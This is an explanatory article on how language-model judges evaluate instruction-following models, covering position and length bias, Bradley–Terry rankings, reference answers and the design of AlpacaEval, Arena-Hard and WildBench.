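# Automatic evaluation of instruction-following models against reference answers, and the problem of length bias

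## How a language model judges another model's answers

An instruction-following model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a language model trained to carry out requests written in ordinary language. Since 2023, researchers who compare these models have used another language model, the judge, to do much of the comparing. The judge reads two answers to the same instruction and picks the better one. This method is fast and cheap, but judges often favor longer answers by more than their content merits, a well-known weakness called length bias.

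A simple program can mark a multiple-choice exam against an answer key, but most everyday requests have no key. For example, if a user asks "How do I stop a cut apple from going brown?", one model might reply, "Rub the cut side with lemon juice and keep the apple in the fridge." Another might reply, "A cut apple goes brown when air reaches an enzyme in its flesh. To slow this down, rub the cut side with lemon juice, because the acid hinders the enzyme, and keep the apple in the fridge, because the cold slows the reaction. Lime juice works too." Both replies are right, though somebody packing a lunch may want the first and somebody curious may want the second. Nobody could list every good reply in advance.

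Older automatic measures, such as BLEU for translations and ROUGE for summaries, count the words and phrases a text shares with a reference. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) points out that this overlap often misses a text's finer qualities. For example, "Soak the slices briefly in salt water" is also sound advice, but it shares almost no words with the brief answer above. Exam scores don't help much either. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) compared LLaMA-13B, which had no training in following instructions, with a smaller model, Vicuna-7B, fine-tuned on about 3,000 conversations. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, LLaMA-13B scored 47.0 and Vicuna-7B scored 37.3. When GPT-4 graded their answers to open-ended questions out of ten, LLaMA-13B scored 2.61 and Vicuna-7B scored 5.95.

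People can judge the answers, preferably by comparing them, since different people rarely score on the same scale. But careful comparison is slow. In *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), graduate students took three to five minutes to fact-check and compare each pair of answers. At four minutes a pair, a thousand comparisons take about 67 hours, and every new model requires new comparisons. Even then, two of these experts agreed on only 79% to 90% of pairs, mostly because some prompts had no single correct answer.

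Zheng and colleagues therefore tested whether GPT-4 could replace human voters. Among clear preferences, GPT-4 agreed with their human experts 85% of the time, and the experts agreed with one another 81% of the time. With ties and inconsistent verdicts included, the figures fell to 66% and 63%. The researchers still considered the agreement high enough to propose GPT-4 as a practical substitute for people.

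### One comparison, step by step

Suppose the two apple answers come from two different models. A program inserts the instruction and both answers into a fixed prompt for the judge, labeling the answers A and B and leaving out the models' names. The version that Zheng and colleagues published tells the model to act as an impartial judge and consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. It also says "Do not allow the length of the responses to influence your evaluation", which is in slight tension with considering depth and level of detail. The judge then writes a short comparison and ends with A, B, or C for a tie.

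Judges differ in how much they write before giving a verdict. Among those tested on *JudgeBench* (2024), a benchmark for judges, one states only its preference, while another writes its own answer to the instruction before analysing the two candidates. Writing an answer first can reduce errors. Zheng and colleagues found that, in 20 judgments on ten mathematics questions, GPT-4 passed a wrong answer as correct 14 times under the default prompt and 6 times when the prompt required it to solve the problem first.

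A program can get a finer result than a single letter by reading the probabilities the judge assigns to the two labels. A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Suppose the judge assigns 0.60 to the label of the long apple answer, 0.15 to the label of the brief one, and the remainder to other tokens. The program drops the remainder and rescales, which gives a preference probability of 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.15) = 0.80 for the long answer and 0.20 for the brief one. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that such probabilities gave more accurate estimates of how strong the models were than a plain count of wins.

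The program then repeats the comparison with the answers swapped, to account for position bias, a judge's tendency to prefer an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. In a 2023 example from Zheng and colleagues, two models had answered a question about business etiquette in Japan. GPT-4 preferred whichever answer came first, each time describing it as the more detailed one. To measure the effect, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write two similar answers to each of 80 questions and showed every pair to the judges in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders for 65% of the pairs, GPT-3.5 for 46%, and Claude-v1, an early Anthropic model, for 24%. Claude-v1 mostly chose the first answer. Zheng and colleagues note that the test was hard, since people could not always tell the answers apart either.

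Newer judges still show position bias. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four judges had to choose between two summaries, with no option of a tie. Swapping the order reversed the verdict in 24% of pairs for the most consistent judge, GPT-OSS-120b, and in 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1. The direction and strength of the bias also vary between judges. Early judges mostly favoured the first answer, but *BayesJudge* (2026) reports a strong bias towards the second for Claude Haiku 4.5 and almost none for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. An evaluator who changes judges therefore cannot assume that the same correction for position bias will work.

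The program can ask the judge to compare each pair of answers in both orders and average the results. If the judge gives the long apple answer a probability of 0.80 when it comes first and 0.60 when it comes second, the program records 0.70. Zheng and colleagues, whose judge replied with letters instead of probabilities, used a stricter rule. An answer wins only if the judge prefers it in both orders, and anything else is a tie. Choosing the order at random and asking once takes half as many queries. The errors then tend to cancel over many instructions, though any single verdict may still be wrong. Xu and colleagues found that asking twice worked better than random order for stronger judges.

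### From preferences to a ranking

Twenty models already make 190 pairs, so many benchmarks compare each model with one fixed model, the baseline, instead of with every other model. Each tested model answers the same list of instructions, and the judge compares each answer with the baseline's answer to the same instruction. AlpacaEval, a popular benchmark of this type, has used GPT-4 Turbo as its baseline.

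The score, called the win rate, is the average probability, in per cent, that the judge prefers the tested model's answer to the baseline's. If the probabilities for three instructions are 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2, the average is 0.5, a win rate of 50%. Counting outright wins would give one in three, or 33%, because a count doesn't reflect that the first preference was strong and the second nearly even. When the judge sees each pair of answers in both orders, a model compared with its own answers scores exactly 50%.

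A win rate only describes how a model does against one particular opponent. To combine results from many different pairings, statisticians use the Bradley–Terry model, which R. A. Bradley and M. E. Terry published in 1952. It relies on the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability:

σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The logistic function σ(x) equals 0.5 at x = 0 and approaches 1 as x grows and 0 as x falls. For example, σ(1) is about 0.73, σ(2) about 0.88 and σ(−2) about 0.12. The Bradley–Terry model gives each competitor a strength and sets the chance that A beats B to σ(A's strength − B's strength).

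Suppose three models have strengths of 2, 1 and 0. The first beats the second with probability σ(2 − 1) = 0.73, and the second beats the third with the same probability. The first beats the third with probability σ(2 − 0) = 0.88, which we can calculate even if nobody has ever compared the two. These probabilities depend only on differences in strength, so adding 10 to every strength would not change them. In practice, the strengths are unknown, and a program searches for the ones that make the observed votes most likely. Leaderboards often convert these strengths to the scale of Elo ratings in chess, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one and a 100-point lead means a 64% chance of winning.

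The formula assumes that a single number per model can account for all its results, so it cannot represent a cycle in which the first model beats the second, the second beats the third and the third beats the first. *DIAL* (2026) notes that statisticians have extended the formula with a term for the order in which the two items appear, so that the estimated strengths no longer include the advantage of appearing first.

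### Chatbot Arena and the human standard

A judge's ranking must itself be checked, usually against Chatbot Arena, a public website opened in spring 2023 by LMSYS, a group of researchers from several universities. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes its move to a separate site, LMArena, under researchers at UC Berkeley. It took its present name, Arena, in January 2026 and is now a company that sells evaluations to customers including AI developers.

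A visitor to Arena's site types any prompt, and the site picks two unnamed models and shows their answers side by side. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes a main mode in which the visitor may continue the conversation before voting. The visitor can vote for either model, call a tie or reject both answers as bad, and sees the models' names only after voting. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes from these anonymous contests count towards the official ranking, which the company computes with the Bradley–Terry model.

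These votes have several strengths as a standard. Voters do not see the models' brands, so they cannot favour one. They also bring their own questions, so developers cannot prepare a model for a fixed list. The number of votes is also large. The site had about 240,000 in January 2024, and by June 2026 its chief executive, Angelopoulos, put the total at more than 82 million in *$100M in eight months*. To check the votes' quality, Chiang and colleagues compared 160 early ones with the verdicts of graduate students who fact-checked the answers. Voters agreed with the students 73% to 83% of the time, somewhat less often than the students agreed with each other. Chiang and colleagues attributed most of the gap to voters who had made mistakes or overlooked factual errors.

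AI developers follow the Arena ranking closely. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, describes it as the leaderboard of every major laboratory. Arena votes are also used in research on judges, and *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024) treats them as the ground truth for one of its comparisons. These uses give a lot of weight to a crowd that, as Chiang and colleagues expected, consists largely of hobbyists and researchers.

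Researchers measure how closely a judge's ranking matches Arena's with a rank correlation, which is 1 when the two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. For n models, Spearman's version is 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / (n × (n² − 1)). Suppose Arena's voters rank four models W, X, Y, Z, from best to worst, and the judge's win rates put them in the order X, W, Y, Z. W and X each differ by one place and the others by none, so the squared differences add up to 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8.

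Kendall's correlation is based on pairs of models. Four models make six pairs, and the two rankings agree on the order of five and disagree on one, W and X. The correlation is the number of agreements minus the number of disagreements, divided by the number of pairs, which gives (5 − 1) / 6, or about 0.67.

Spearman and Kendall correlations can give quite different impressions of the same result. Xu and colleagues ranked 20 models by their win rates against a fixed baseline and compared this ranking with Chatbot Arena's. The Spearman correlation was 0.95, which looks close to perfect, but the Kendall correlation was 0.82, which means that the judge and the Arena's voters disagreed about the order of roughly 17 of the 190 pairs of models.

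Swapping the order of two answers does not reduce length bias, because the same answer is longer in either position. A model that writes longer answers can therefore gain preference probability on many instructions, which raises its win rate and ranking, even if its answers are no better.

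## Two kinds of reference answer: one to match and one to beat

Researchers use the word "reference" for two kinds of answer. A gold reference is an answer that somebody considers correct or exemplary, and a tested model scores well by matching it. A baseline answer is one that the model scores well by beating, so it may be mediocre or even wrong.

Suppose the gold reference for the apple question is "Rub the cut side with lemon juice and keep the apple in the fridge." A model that repeats this sentence gets the highest possible score. If the sentence is instead the baseline's answer, repeating it gets a preference probability of only 0.5, and a better answer gets more.

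*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) calls AlpacaEval "reference-free", although the judge compares every answer with a baseline model's. "Reference" here means a gold reference, and AlpacaEval's calculation doesn't treat the baseline's answer as correct. Swapping the two models would simply turn a win rate of 70% into one of 30%.

### Measuring similarity to a gold reference

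The simplest way to use a gold reference is a word-overlap measure such as ROUGE. Its common version ROUGE-L looks for the longest sequence of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with or without other words in between. If this sequence has L words, the usual score is

ROUGE-L = 2L / (words in the answer + words in the gold reference)

The lemon juice sentence has 14 words. With that sentence as the gold reference, three other answers get these scores:

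| Answer | Words | L | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Rub the cut side with lemon juice and keep the apple in the oven." | 14 | 13 | 0.93 |
| The long apple answer, with the same advice and the reasons for it | 47 | 14 | 0.46 |
| "Soak the slices briefly in salt water." | 7 | 2 | 0.19 |

The worst advice gets the highest score because it differs from the gold reference by only one word. The salt water answer scores lowest because it shares only "the" and "in" with the reference. The long answer contains the entire reference in the right order, but its 33 extra words bring its score below 0.5. ROUGE-L therefore penalizes long answers when the gold reference is brief, whereas judges tend to favor them.

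BERTScore compares meanings instead of exact words. A language model first turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that depends on the token and its context. The similarity of two embeddings u and v is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The cosine similarity of two token embeddings is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. For each token in the answer, BERTScore finds the most similar token in the gold reference, and the average of these similarities is the precision, P. Doing the same for each token in the reference gives the recall, R, and the final score is 2PR / (P + R). BERTScore would therefore give "refrigerator" a lot of credit for matching "fridge", while ROUGE-L would give it none.

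This helps with paraphrases, but soaking apple slices in salt water is a different answer from using lemon juice and a fridge, and also a good one. Similarity to a single text cannot reliably separate other good answers from bad ones. "Oven" may even score well, since ovens and fridges turn up in similar contexts. More gold references would help, but Dubois and colleagues point out that it is difficult to collect a set covering all the valid answers to an open-ended request.

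Doostmohammadi, Holmström and Kuhlmann (2024), in *How Reliable Are Automatic Evaluation Methods for Instruction-Tuned LLMs?*, measured how often such scores put answers in the same order as human raters, counting ties. On English tasks with short answers, ROUGE-L reached 0.90, almost as high as GPT-4 with a gold reference, at 0.93. On tasks with long answers, ROUGE-L fell to 0.48 and BERTScore reached 0.54. ROUGE-L can also score wrong short answers too high. In one task the possible answers were "B entails A", "B contradicts A" and "B neutral A", so a wrong choice still matched two words out of three. BERTScore was less reliable on a paraphrasing task, because it did not show whether the model had changed enough of the words.

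### Showing the gold reference to the judge

In reference-guided judging, the program adds a gold reference to the judge's prompt, next to the instruction and the two answers. The judge still picks the better answer, but it can check facts against the reference. A capable judge may also recognize that salt water is a valid alternative to lemon juice, which a similarity score cannot do.

*GPBam* (2026), a benchmark of German public law exams, uses this method because two adequate legal solutions can differ widely in wording. Three judges from different developers each read the case, a reference solution and the model's essay, then grade the essay without comparing it to a competing answer. The score is the median of their grades, so one harsh or lenient judge has little influence. To check the scale, the researchers also submit the reference solution itself, the solution to a different case,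 and an answer that only repeats the facts.

A gold reference can also make a judge too strict. In tests by Doostmohammadi and colleagues, GPT-4 marked down good answers to free-form tasks, such as writing a title, when they differed from the reference. Without the reference, though, GPT-4 was too generous. It gave the lowest grade to 65% of the answers that people had graded lowest, compared with 88% when it had the reference. On long answers, the reference raised its agreement with people only from 0.50 to 0.58.

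### HREF: the same judges with and without a human answer

Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested the method on a wider range of tasks in *HREF*. They collected 438 instructions, each with a human-written answer, across 11 task types. Most came from No Robots, a public dataset of human-written instructions and answers. Hired experts wrote the rest, which concern scientific texts.

For each instruction, the researchers took answers from four models, drawn from a pool of 32, and paired each with the baseline answer from Llama-3.1-405B. Two of the four answers were longer than the baseline's and two were shorter, so that length would not indicate which answer was better. Four people judged each of the 1,752 pairs without seeing the human-written answer.

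Lyu and colleagues measured the judge's agreement with people by setting aside one of the four human verdicts and checking whether the judge's verdict matched the most common one among the other three. They repeated this for each of the four verdicts and averaged the results. To measure agreement among people, they did the same calculation with the set-aside verdict in place of the judge's and got 67.0%. Random choice reached 48.2%, and always picking the shorter answer reached 53.2%.

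The human-written answer raised Llama-3.1-70B's agreement from 66.2% to 67.9%, GPT-4 Turbo's from 64.8% to 66.4%, and GPT-4's from 59.4% to 62.6%. The smallest judge, another Llama 3.1 model, fell from 58.7% to 56.8%. Lyu and colleagues suggest that a model needs a certain level of ability to use a reference properly.

The averages hide large differences between tasks. The table below gives the percentage agreement for Llama-3.1-70B, for a simple embedding method and for people. The embedding method uses the language model RoBERTa to turn each answer into a single embedding, then picks the answer closer to the human-written one.

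| Task | Llama-3.1-70B alone | With the human answer | Embedding similarity | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brainstorming | 65.3 | 62.5 | 48.4 | 62.6 |
| Open questions | 58.5 | 55.3 | 60.5 | 59.5 |
| Questions about a given text | 64.8 | 73.0 | 68.8 | 71.9 |
| Extracting information | 69.7 | 75.6 | 69.9 | 73.8 |
| Writing new text | 64.1 | 70.3 | 64.1 | 66.3 |
| Rewriting | 73.4 | 75.4 | 64.8 | 69.9 |
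| Summarizing | 68.0 | 66.9 | 61.0 | 63.4 |
| Classifying | 66.0 | 68.1 | 61.9 | 69.8 |
| Fact checking | 69.0 | 64.0 | 71.5 | 71.0 |
| Combining several documents | 63.5 | 66.0 | 55.5 | 62.8 |
| Reasoning over numbers | 66.8 | 73.8 | 70.0 | 74.3 |
| All tasks | 66.2 | 67.9 | 62.5 | 67.0 |

The human answer helped this judge on seven tasks, most on questions about a given text and reasoning over numbers, which usually have one right answer. It lowered agreement on brainstorming, open questions, summarizing and fact checking. Embedding similarity did better than the judge on open questions and fact checking, whether or not the judge was given the human answer.

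Whether a task has a single right answer explains only part of the pattern. Agreement rose by six points on writing new text, such as a poem about tacos, and fell by five on fact checking. Both GPT-4 judges improved on fact checking when they had the human answer, so the pattern also depends partly on the judge. With about 160 pairs per task on average, differences of two or three points may be due to chance.

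Lyu and colleagues then chose the best method for each task. This combination reached 69.4%, above the agreement among people. But they chose the methods on the same pairs they used to score them, so the figure would probably be somewhat lower on new instructions.

They also asked the judges to compare each model's answer directly with the human one. Every judge strongly preferred the model's, perhaps because of its style. Yet when the same human answers served as gold references, the three larger judges agreed better with people. A reference answer can therefore help a judge evaluate other answers even when the judge prefers almost all of them to it.

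The finished HREF benchmark has 4,258 instructions and uses both kinds of reference answer. The judge decides whether each tested model's answer is better than Llama-3.1-405B's, and on most tasks it can also consult a human-written answer.

### When a gold reference helps a newer judge

Later experiments have found larger gains than HREF did. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RAVEL*, used GPT-5.2 to judge long pieces of writing, with professional texts as most of the gold references. People with a background in writing rated the models' texts, and the researchers counted how often GPT-5.2 put two texts in the same order as the human ratings. They then removed the gold reference from the prompt:

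| Writing task | Agreement with the reference (%) | Without it (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Filling a gap in a text | 88 | 72 |
| Expanding an outline | 88 | 64 |
| Revising a draft | 90 | 64 |
| Writing a whole text from a short brief | 92 | 56 |

Removing the scoring rubric instead of the reference did less damage on every task. The fall to 56% is surprising because a short brief leaves a writer a lot of freedom, so a single reference should help least there. The way the test was built may explain some of the fall. Feng and colleagues derived the instructions from the professional texts, so each reference fits its instruction unusually closely. They also took the reference out of a prompt designed to include one, and a prompt written for a judge without a reference might have done better.

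The wording of the prompt matters. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, tested 11 judges on five sets of human preferences, with GPT-4o writing most of the references. Their own prompt without a reference averaged 73.7% accuracy. HREF's prompt, which includes a reference but few instructions for using it, averaged 74.8%. A prompt with instructions to check facts against the reference and assess how closely each answer matched it averaged 79.1%.

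That last prompt also tells the judge to discourage material that goes beyond the reference. If the reference is brief, the long apple answer would probably lose to a brief one. This rule may counteract length bias, but it also makes the length of the reference part of the standard. If the user wanted to know why apples go brown, a brief reference would push the judge towards the worse answer.

Another reason not to apply the 79.1% to every kind of request is that Shi and colleagues used only part of the HREF data. They left out brainstorming and open questions, among other tasks, partly because such tasks are more subjective. The human answer had lowered Llama-3.1-70B's agreement with people on both brainstorming and open questions.

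Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, found that a correct reference can make judges less precise. They asked judges to find errors in summaries of news articles and measured precision, the share of a judge's complaints that pointed to a real error. Showing the judge the original article raised precision, but also showing a correct reference summary removed 82% of that gain. A reference helped on questions with a single answer. But a news article has many acceptable summaries, so a judge may mistake a difference from the reference for an error.

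### Weak and wrong references

A reference doesn't have to come from an excellent model to be of some use. With Llama-3.1-70B as the judge, Shi and colleagues measured an average accuracy of 83.2% without a reference and 85.6% with references from GPT-4o. References from Tulu-2-7B, a much weaker model, gave an average of 83.4%, barely better than no reference. With GPT-4o as the judge, references it had written itself raised accuracy only slightly, from 86.8% to 87.6%.

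Shi and colleagues also had an expert correct some of GPT-4o's references for a set of deliberately misleading comparisons, and GPT-4o's accuracy on that set rose from 86.8% to 88.4%. The expert corrected references for 23 cases, all of which GPT-4o had previously judged wrongly, so any change in those verdicts was likely to be an improvement. The gain is therefore weak evidence of what human editing would do for a random sample.

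Wrong references are more dangerous. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, had experts mark 1,200 answers to finance, mathematics and reasoning questions as correct or incorrect. They measured agreement between judges and experts with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. On questions that GPT-4o could answer correctly, kappa was 0.69 with a human-written reference and 0.46 without one. When the researchers edited the human references to make them wrong, kappa fell to 0.21. An unrelated reference, taken from another question, gave 0.50, so judges could apparently ignore an irrelevant reference but not a wrong one that looked right.

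Real benchmarks contain such mistakes too. Krumdick and colleagues checked 40 reference answers that GPT-4 had written for MT-Bench, a widely used set of test questions, and found that 15 were wrong or reached the right result by invalid reasoning.

However, judges do not always follow a wrong reference. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced the correct answers to factual questions with other names or terms and told 13 judges to grade by the reference they were given. For example, if the new reference named Jens Lehmann, an answer naming Lehmann should count as correct, whatever the judge had learned about football. Randomly swapping the answers to a set of science questions lowered GPT-4o's grading accuracy from 98.5% to 49.8%. The judges often rejected answers that matched the reference because they conflicted with what the judges had learned in training.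 When the swapped reference agreed with something a judge had learned incorrectly, the difference in accuracy almost disappeared.

These results are consistent if judges follow a wrong reference when it looks plausible but not when it is obviously false. Krumdick and colleagues kept the style of the original references and changed only some of the facts or reasoning, whereas random swaps could produce absurd answers. Lee and colleagues found smaller drops when they used plausible substitutes. GPT-5 dropped much less than GPT-4o on the same science questions, from 97.6% to 95.3%, so newer judges may be better at following a reference that contradicts what they learned in training. This matters when the reference is more up to date than the judge.

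A judge can also write its own reference, as GPT-4 did when it solved mathematics problems before grading them. This works well as long as the judge can solve the problem. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) reports that a judge whose own answer is wrong may penalize correct answers, and recommends the method only for subjects that the judge usually gets right. In the tests by Krumdick and colleagues, GPT-4o compared pairs of answers to questions it could not answer itself. When it used its own references, its kappa was only 0.16.

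People can write better references, but the work is slow. Krumdick and colleagues' experts spent about an hour writing, cleaning up and verifying each finance question and its answer. At that rate, a benchmark of 800 instructions would take about 800 hours of expert work. A baseline model can produce 800 answers automatically, and nobody has to verify them, because they serve only as answers to beat.

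## How AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard and WildBench are built

Three benchmarks did much to make comparison with a baseline a common way to test instruction-following models. Stanford researchers released AlpacaEval in 2023, and Arena-Hard and WildBench followed in spring 2024. Arena-Hard comes from the group behind Chatbot Arena, while WildBench draws on a large collection of real chatbot conversations. Each benchmark's designers had to choose the instructions, the baseline, the judge's task and a way to turn judgments into a score.

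### Choosing the instructions

AlpacaEval grew out of *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023), a toolkit for studying how models learn from human preferences. The researchers needed a quick test with realistic instructions. They had a record of what visitors had typed into a public demo of Alpaca, Stanford's instruction-following model, but the demo's terms of use did not allow them to publish it. Instead, they used it as a guide for combining instructions from five public test sets. The resulting 805 instructions include 252 from Self-Instruct, 188 from Open Assistant, 129 from Anthropic's helpfulness data, 80 from Vicuna and 156 from Koala.

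"Discuss the causes of the Great Depression" is typical, and the question about the cut apple would fit in. To test the mixture, Dubois and colleagues picked 200 harmless demo instructions by hand and ran 11 systems on both sets. The two sets of win rates matched closely (r² = 0.97). However, the systems ranged from GPT-4 to a small model not trained to follow instructions, and almost any reasonable test would rank those two correctly.

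AlpacaEval kept the 805 instructions. According to its documentation, copied on Ecosyste.ms' *alpaca_eval* page, 150 random instructions were enough to separate 74 of 78 pairs of models on the first leaderboard. Separating models that are closer in quality takes more instructions. Self-Instruct, the largest of the five sources, was the least useful for telling models apart.

The designers of Arena-Hard wanted harder instructions, and a way to collect new ones without human work. Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, describe the procedure:

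1. Take 200,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena and remove duplicates, conversations with several turns, and prompts in other languages than English.
2. Turn each prompt into an embedding and group similar embeddings, which gives about 4,000 topics.
3. Have GPT-4 Turbo give each prompt one point for each of seven qualities: specificity, domain knowledge, complexity, problem-solving, creativity, technical accuracy and real-world application.
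4. Discard prompts with fewer than 6 points and topics that average below 5. More than 500 topics remain.
5. Choose 250 of these topics at random and two prompts from each, for a total of 500.

The apple question is specific and practical and requires a little knowledge of food, so it might get three points and be excluded. Topics such as game development and mathematical proofs scored high, while "Flirty Texting Strategies" scored low. An earlier blog post, *From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024), gives a stricter threshold of at least 6 points on average per topic.

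The filter worked as intended. When Li and colleagues compared GPT-4 Turbo with the weaker Llama-2-70B on prompts at each score, GPT-4 Turbo's lead grew as the score rose. There is less evidence that the individual ratings are accurate. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the majority of three other models on 85.6% of the labels in a sample of 200 prompts, but Li and colleagues do not report a comparison with human ratings. Filtering all 200,000 prompts cost about $500 with GPT-4 Turbo, or $45 with Llama-3-70B.

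A filter that rewards problem-solving and technical accuracy also changes the benchmark's mix of topics. Lin, Deng and colleagues (2024) found in *WildBench* that coding and debugging made up more than 57% of Arena-Hard. AlpacaEval was unbalanced in the other direction, with only 6% of its instructions about coding and 3% about mathematics, while more than 20 instructions asked for recipes.

Lin and colleagues built WildBench to raise the difficulty without changing the mix of requests. They started with WildChat, a collection of one million conversations between users and chatbots. They removed very short and very long requests, toxic conversations and near-duplicates, and kept only one conversation per device so that no single user would dominate. Three models then rated the difficulty of each task, and the researchers dropped those that all three rated easy. From the rest, they drew 1,500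 tasks in roughly the same proportions as in WildChat, and human reviewers helped reduce these to 1,024.

WildBench's tasks are much longer than those in the other benchmarks, with an average request of 979 characters, compared with 406 in Arena-Hard and 165 in AlpacaEval. Some also include up to four earlier turns of conversation. One user asks for a poetic essay of more than 1,200 words on the G20 summit, with empirical data and references to ancient Indian history. Lin and colleagues had the chosen conversations withheld from the public WildChat data to keep developers from training on them.

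The choice of instructions can affect which model comes out ahead. Llama-3-8B-SimPO beat the much larger Llama-3-70B 44.7% to 34.4% on AlpacaEval, even after correction for length. It lost 33.8 to 41.1 on Arena-Hard and 14 to 21 on WildBench. Lin and colleagues attribute this to AlpacaEval's selection of tasks and its prompt for the judge. Their results support the explanation based on task selection, because AlpacaEval consists mostly of information-seeking tasks, and the smaller model did about as well as the larger one on WildBench's information-seeking and creative tasks.

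### Choosing the baseline

AlpacaFarm's baseline was Davinci003, an OpenAI model from 2022. Dubois and colleagues chose it because researchers knew it well and because it was about as good as the models they were training.

Differences between models are easier to see when the baseline is about as strong as they are. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a model as strong as the baseline wins 50% of the time, and a lead of 1 in log-odds raises this to 73%. Increasing the lead from 3 to 4 is the same improvement, but it raises the win rate only from 95% to 98%, a gain that chance variation can easily hide.

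AlpacaEval soon ran into this problem. Against Davinci003, GPT-4 had a win rate of 95.3%, Claude 88.4% and ChatGPT 86.1%. AlpacaEval 2.0 made GPT-4 Turbo the baseline on January 3, 2024, and GPT-4's win rate fell to 23.6%, according to Dubois and colleagues' later paper on length control. The judge changed at the same time, so the new baseline may not account for the whole drop.

Arena-Hard had to change its baseline for the same reason. The first version compared every model with GPT-4-0314, the March 2023 version of GPT-4. By November 2024, OpenAI's o1-mini had scored 92.0 and o1-preview 90.4, according to the leaderboard copied on Ecosyste.ms' *Arena-Hard-Auto* page.

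Version 2.0 followed in spring 2025, with 500 new hard prompts and 250 creative writing prompts, which the first version had largely neglected. The baseline is OpenAI's o3-mini, according to a summary on GitHub (2026) of the code that adds version 2.0 to NVIDIA's evaluation toolkit. The results in Wizwand's *Chatbot Evaluation on ArenaHard v2* are consistent with this, since o3-mini scores exactly 50. DeepSeek R1 scores 57.4 and Qwen3-32B scores 44, so their scores are back in the range where differences are easy to see.

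WildBench compares each model with three baselines of different strength: GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama-2-70B. Its main score is the average across the three and runs from −100, for losing every comparison heavily, to 100, for winning every one clearly. GPT-4o scored 1.5 against GPT-4 Turbo, 46.3 against Claude 3 Haiku and 59.3 against Llama-2-70B, for an average of 35.7. A weak model that loses almost every time to GPT-4 Turbo can still show some progress against Llama-2-70B, but the judge has to make three times as many comparisons as it would with one baseline.

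### Choosing the judge's task

AlpacaFarm used 13 simulated raters, each with its own combination of language model and prompt. The raters varied because the toolkit was meant to reproduce what happens when a model learns from real people, who disagree. For training, Dubois and colleagues also reversed a quarter of the preferences at random, but they left this noise out of the evaluation.

For a benchmark, such variation only makes scores less reliable, so AlpacaEval replaced the pool with a single GPT-4 judge. It also raised the answer limit from 300 to 2,000 tokens and used new, longer answers from Davinci003. Scores from AlpacaFarm and AlpacaEval are therefore not comparable, even though the instructions are almost the same.

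AlpacaEval's designers worded the judge's prompt to weaken its preference for long answers. They left the score itself uncorrected because, as Dubois and colleagues explain, the human raters in their data had a similar preference. Once AlpacaEval became a public leaderboard, it turned out that developers could exploit the judge's preference in ways that probably would not have worked on people. Since March 12, 2024, AlpacaEval has reported a length-controlled win rate by default.

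The first version of AlpacaEval recorded which of two answers the judge preferred. In version 2.0, GPT-4 Turbo replies with a single token, and the program reads the probabilities of the possible replies. According to the documentation on Ecosyste.ms, the two changes also reduced the judge's length bias, which surprised the designers.

A one-token reply is also cheap. According to the documentation, 805 comparisons cost about $11 and took 20 minutes with the original GPT-4 judge, while version 2.0 needs less than $10 and under three minutes. AlpacaFarm's human raters had cost $242 for each model. A single token includes no explanation, however, so a developer who wants to know why a model lost has to read the answers.

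Arena-Hard requires much more of its judge, because a quick reading may not reveal whether a long program works. The judge in the first version, GPT-4 Turbo, writes its own answer to the prompt before comparing the two candidates. It then chooses one of five verdicts, from a strong preference for the first answer to a strong preference for the second, with a tie in the middle. Li and colleagues added the strong verdicts so that a heavy loss would lower a model's score more than a narrow one, and they found that this helped to separate models. The judge sees every pair in both orders, so evaluating each model takes 1,000 judgments and costs $20 to $25.

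WildBench gives its judge a checklist of five to ten questions for each task. The checklist for the G20 essay has questions about whether the text has more than 1,200 words, includes enough data, and refers to ancient Indian history. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus wrote the checklists, and people reviewed them. The judge, GPT-4 Turbo, analyzes the two answers and gives one of five verdicts, much as in Arena-Hard.

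A checklist partly replaces a gold reference, since it lists what a good answer needs without favoring one way of writing it. It also lets the judge legitimately consider length when the user has asked for a long text. In a second test, the judge grades single answers from 1 to 10 without a baseline. Checklists raised this test's correlation with Chatbot Arena's ratings only slightly, from 0.905 to 0.925. The second test is the cheaper of the two; it costs $5 and takes ten minutes per model.

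### Turning judgments into a score

AlpacaEval's raw score is the win rate. Arena-Hard instead fits the Bradley–Terry model to all the comparisons and converts each model's strength back into a win rate against the baseline. Li and colleagues describe this as more stable than the win rate alone, but as long as every comparison involves the same baseline, the result should be close to an average of the verdicts in which strong ones count for more. A clearer advantage is that researchers can add terms to the Bradley–Terry model, such as the difference in length between the two answers. Li and colleagues later used this to add style control.

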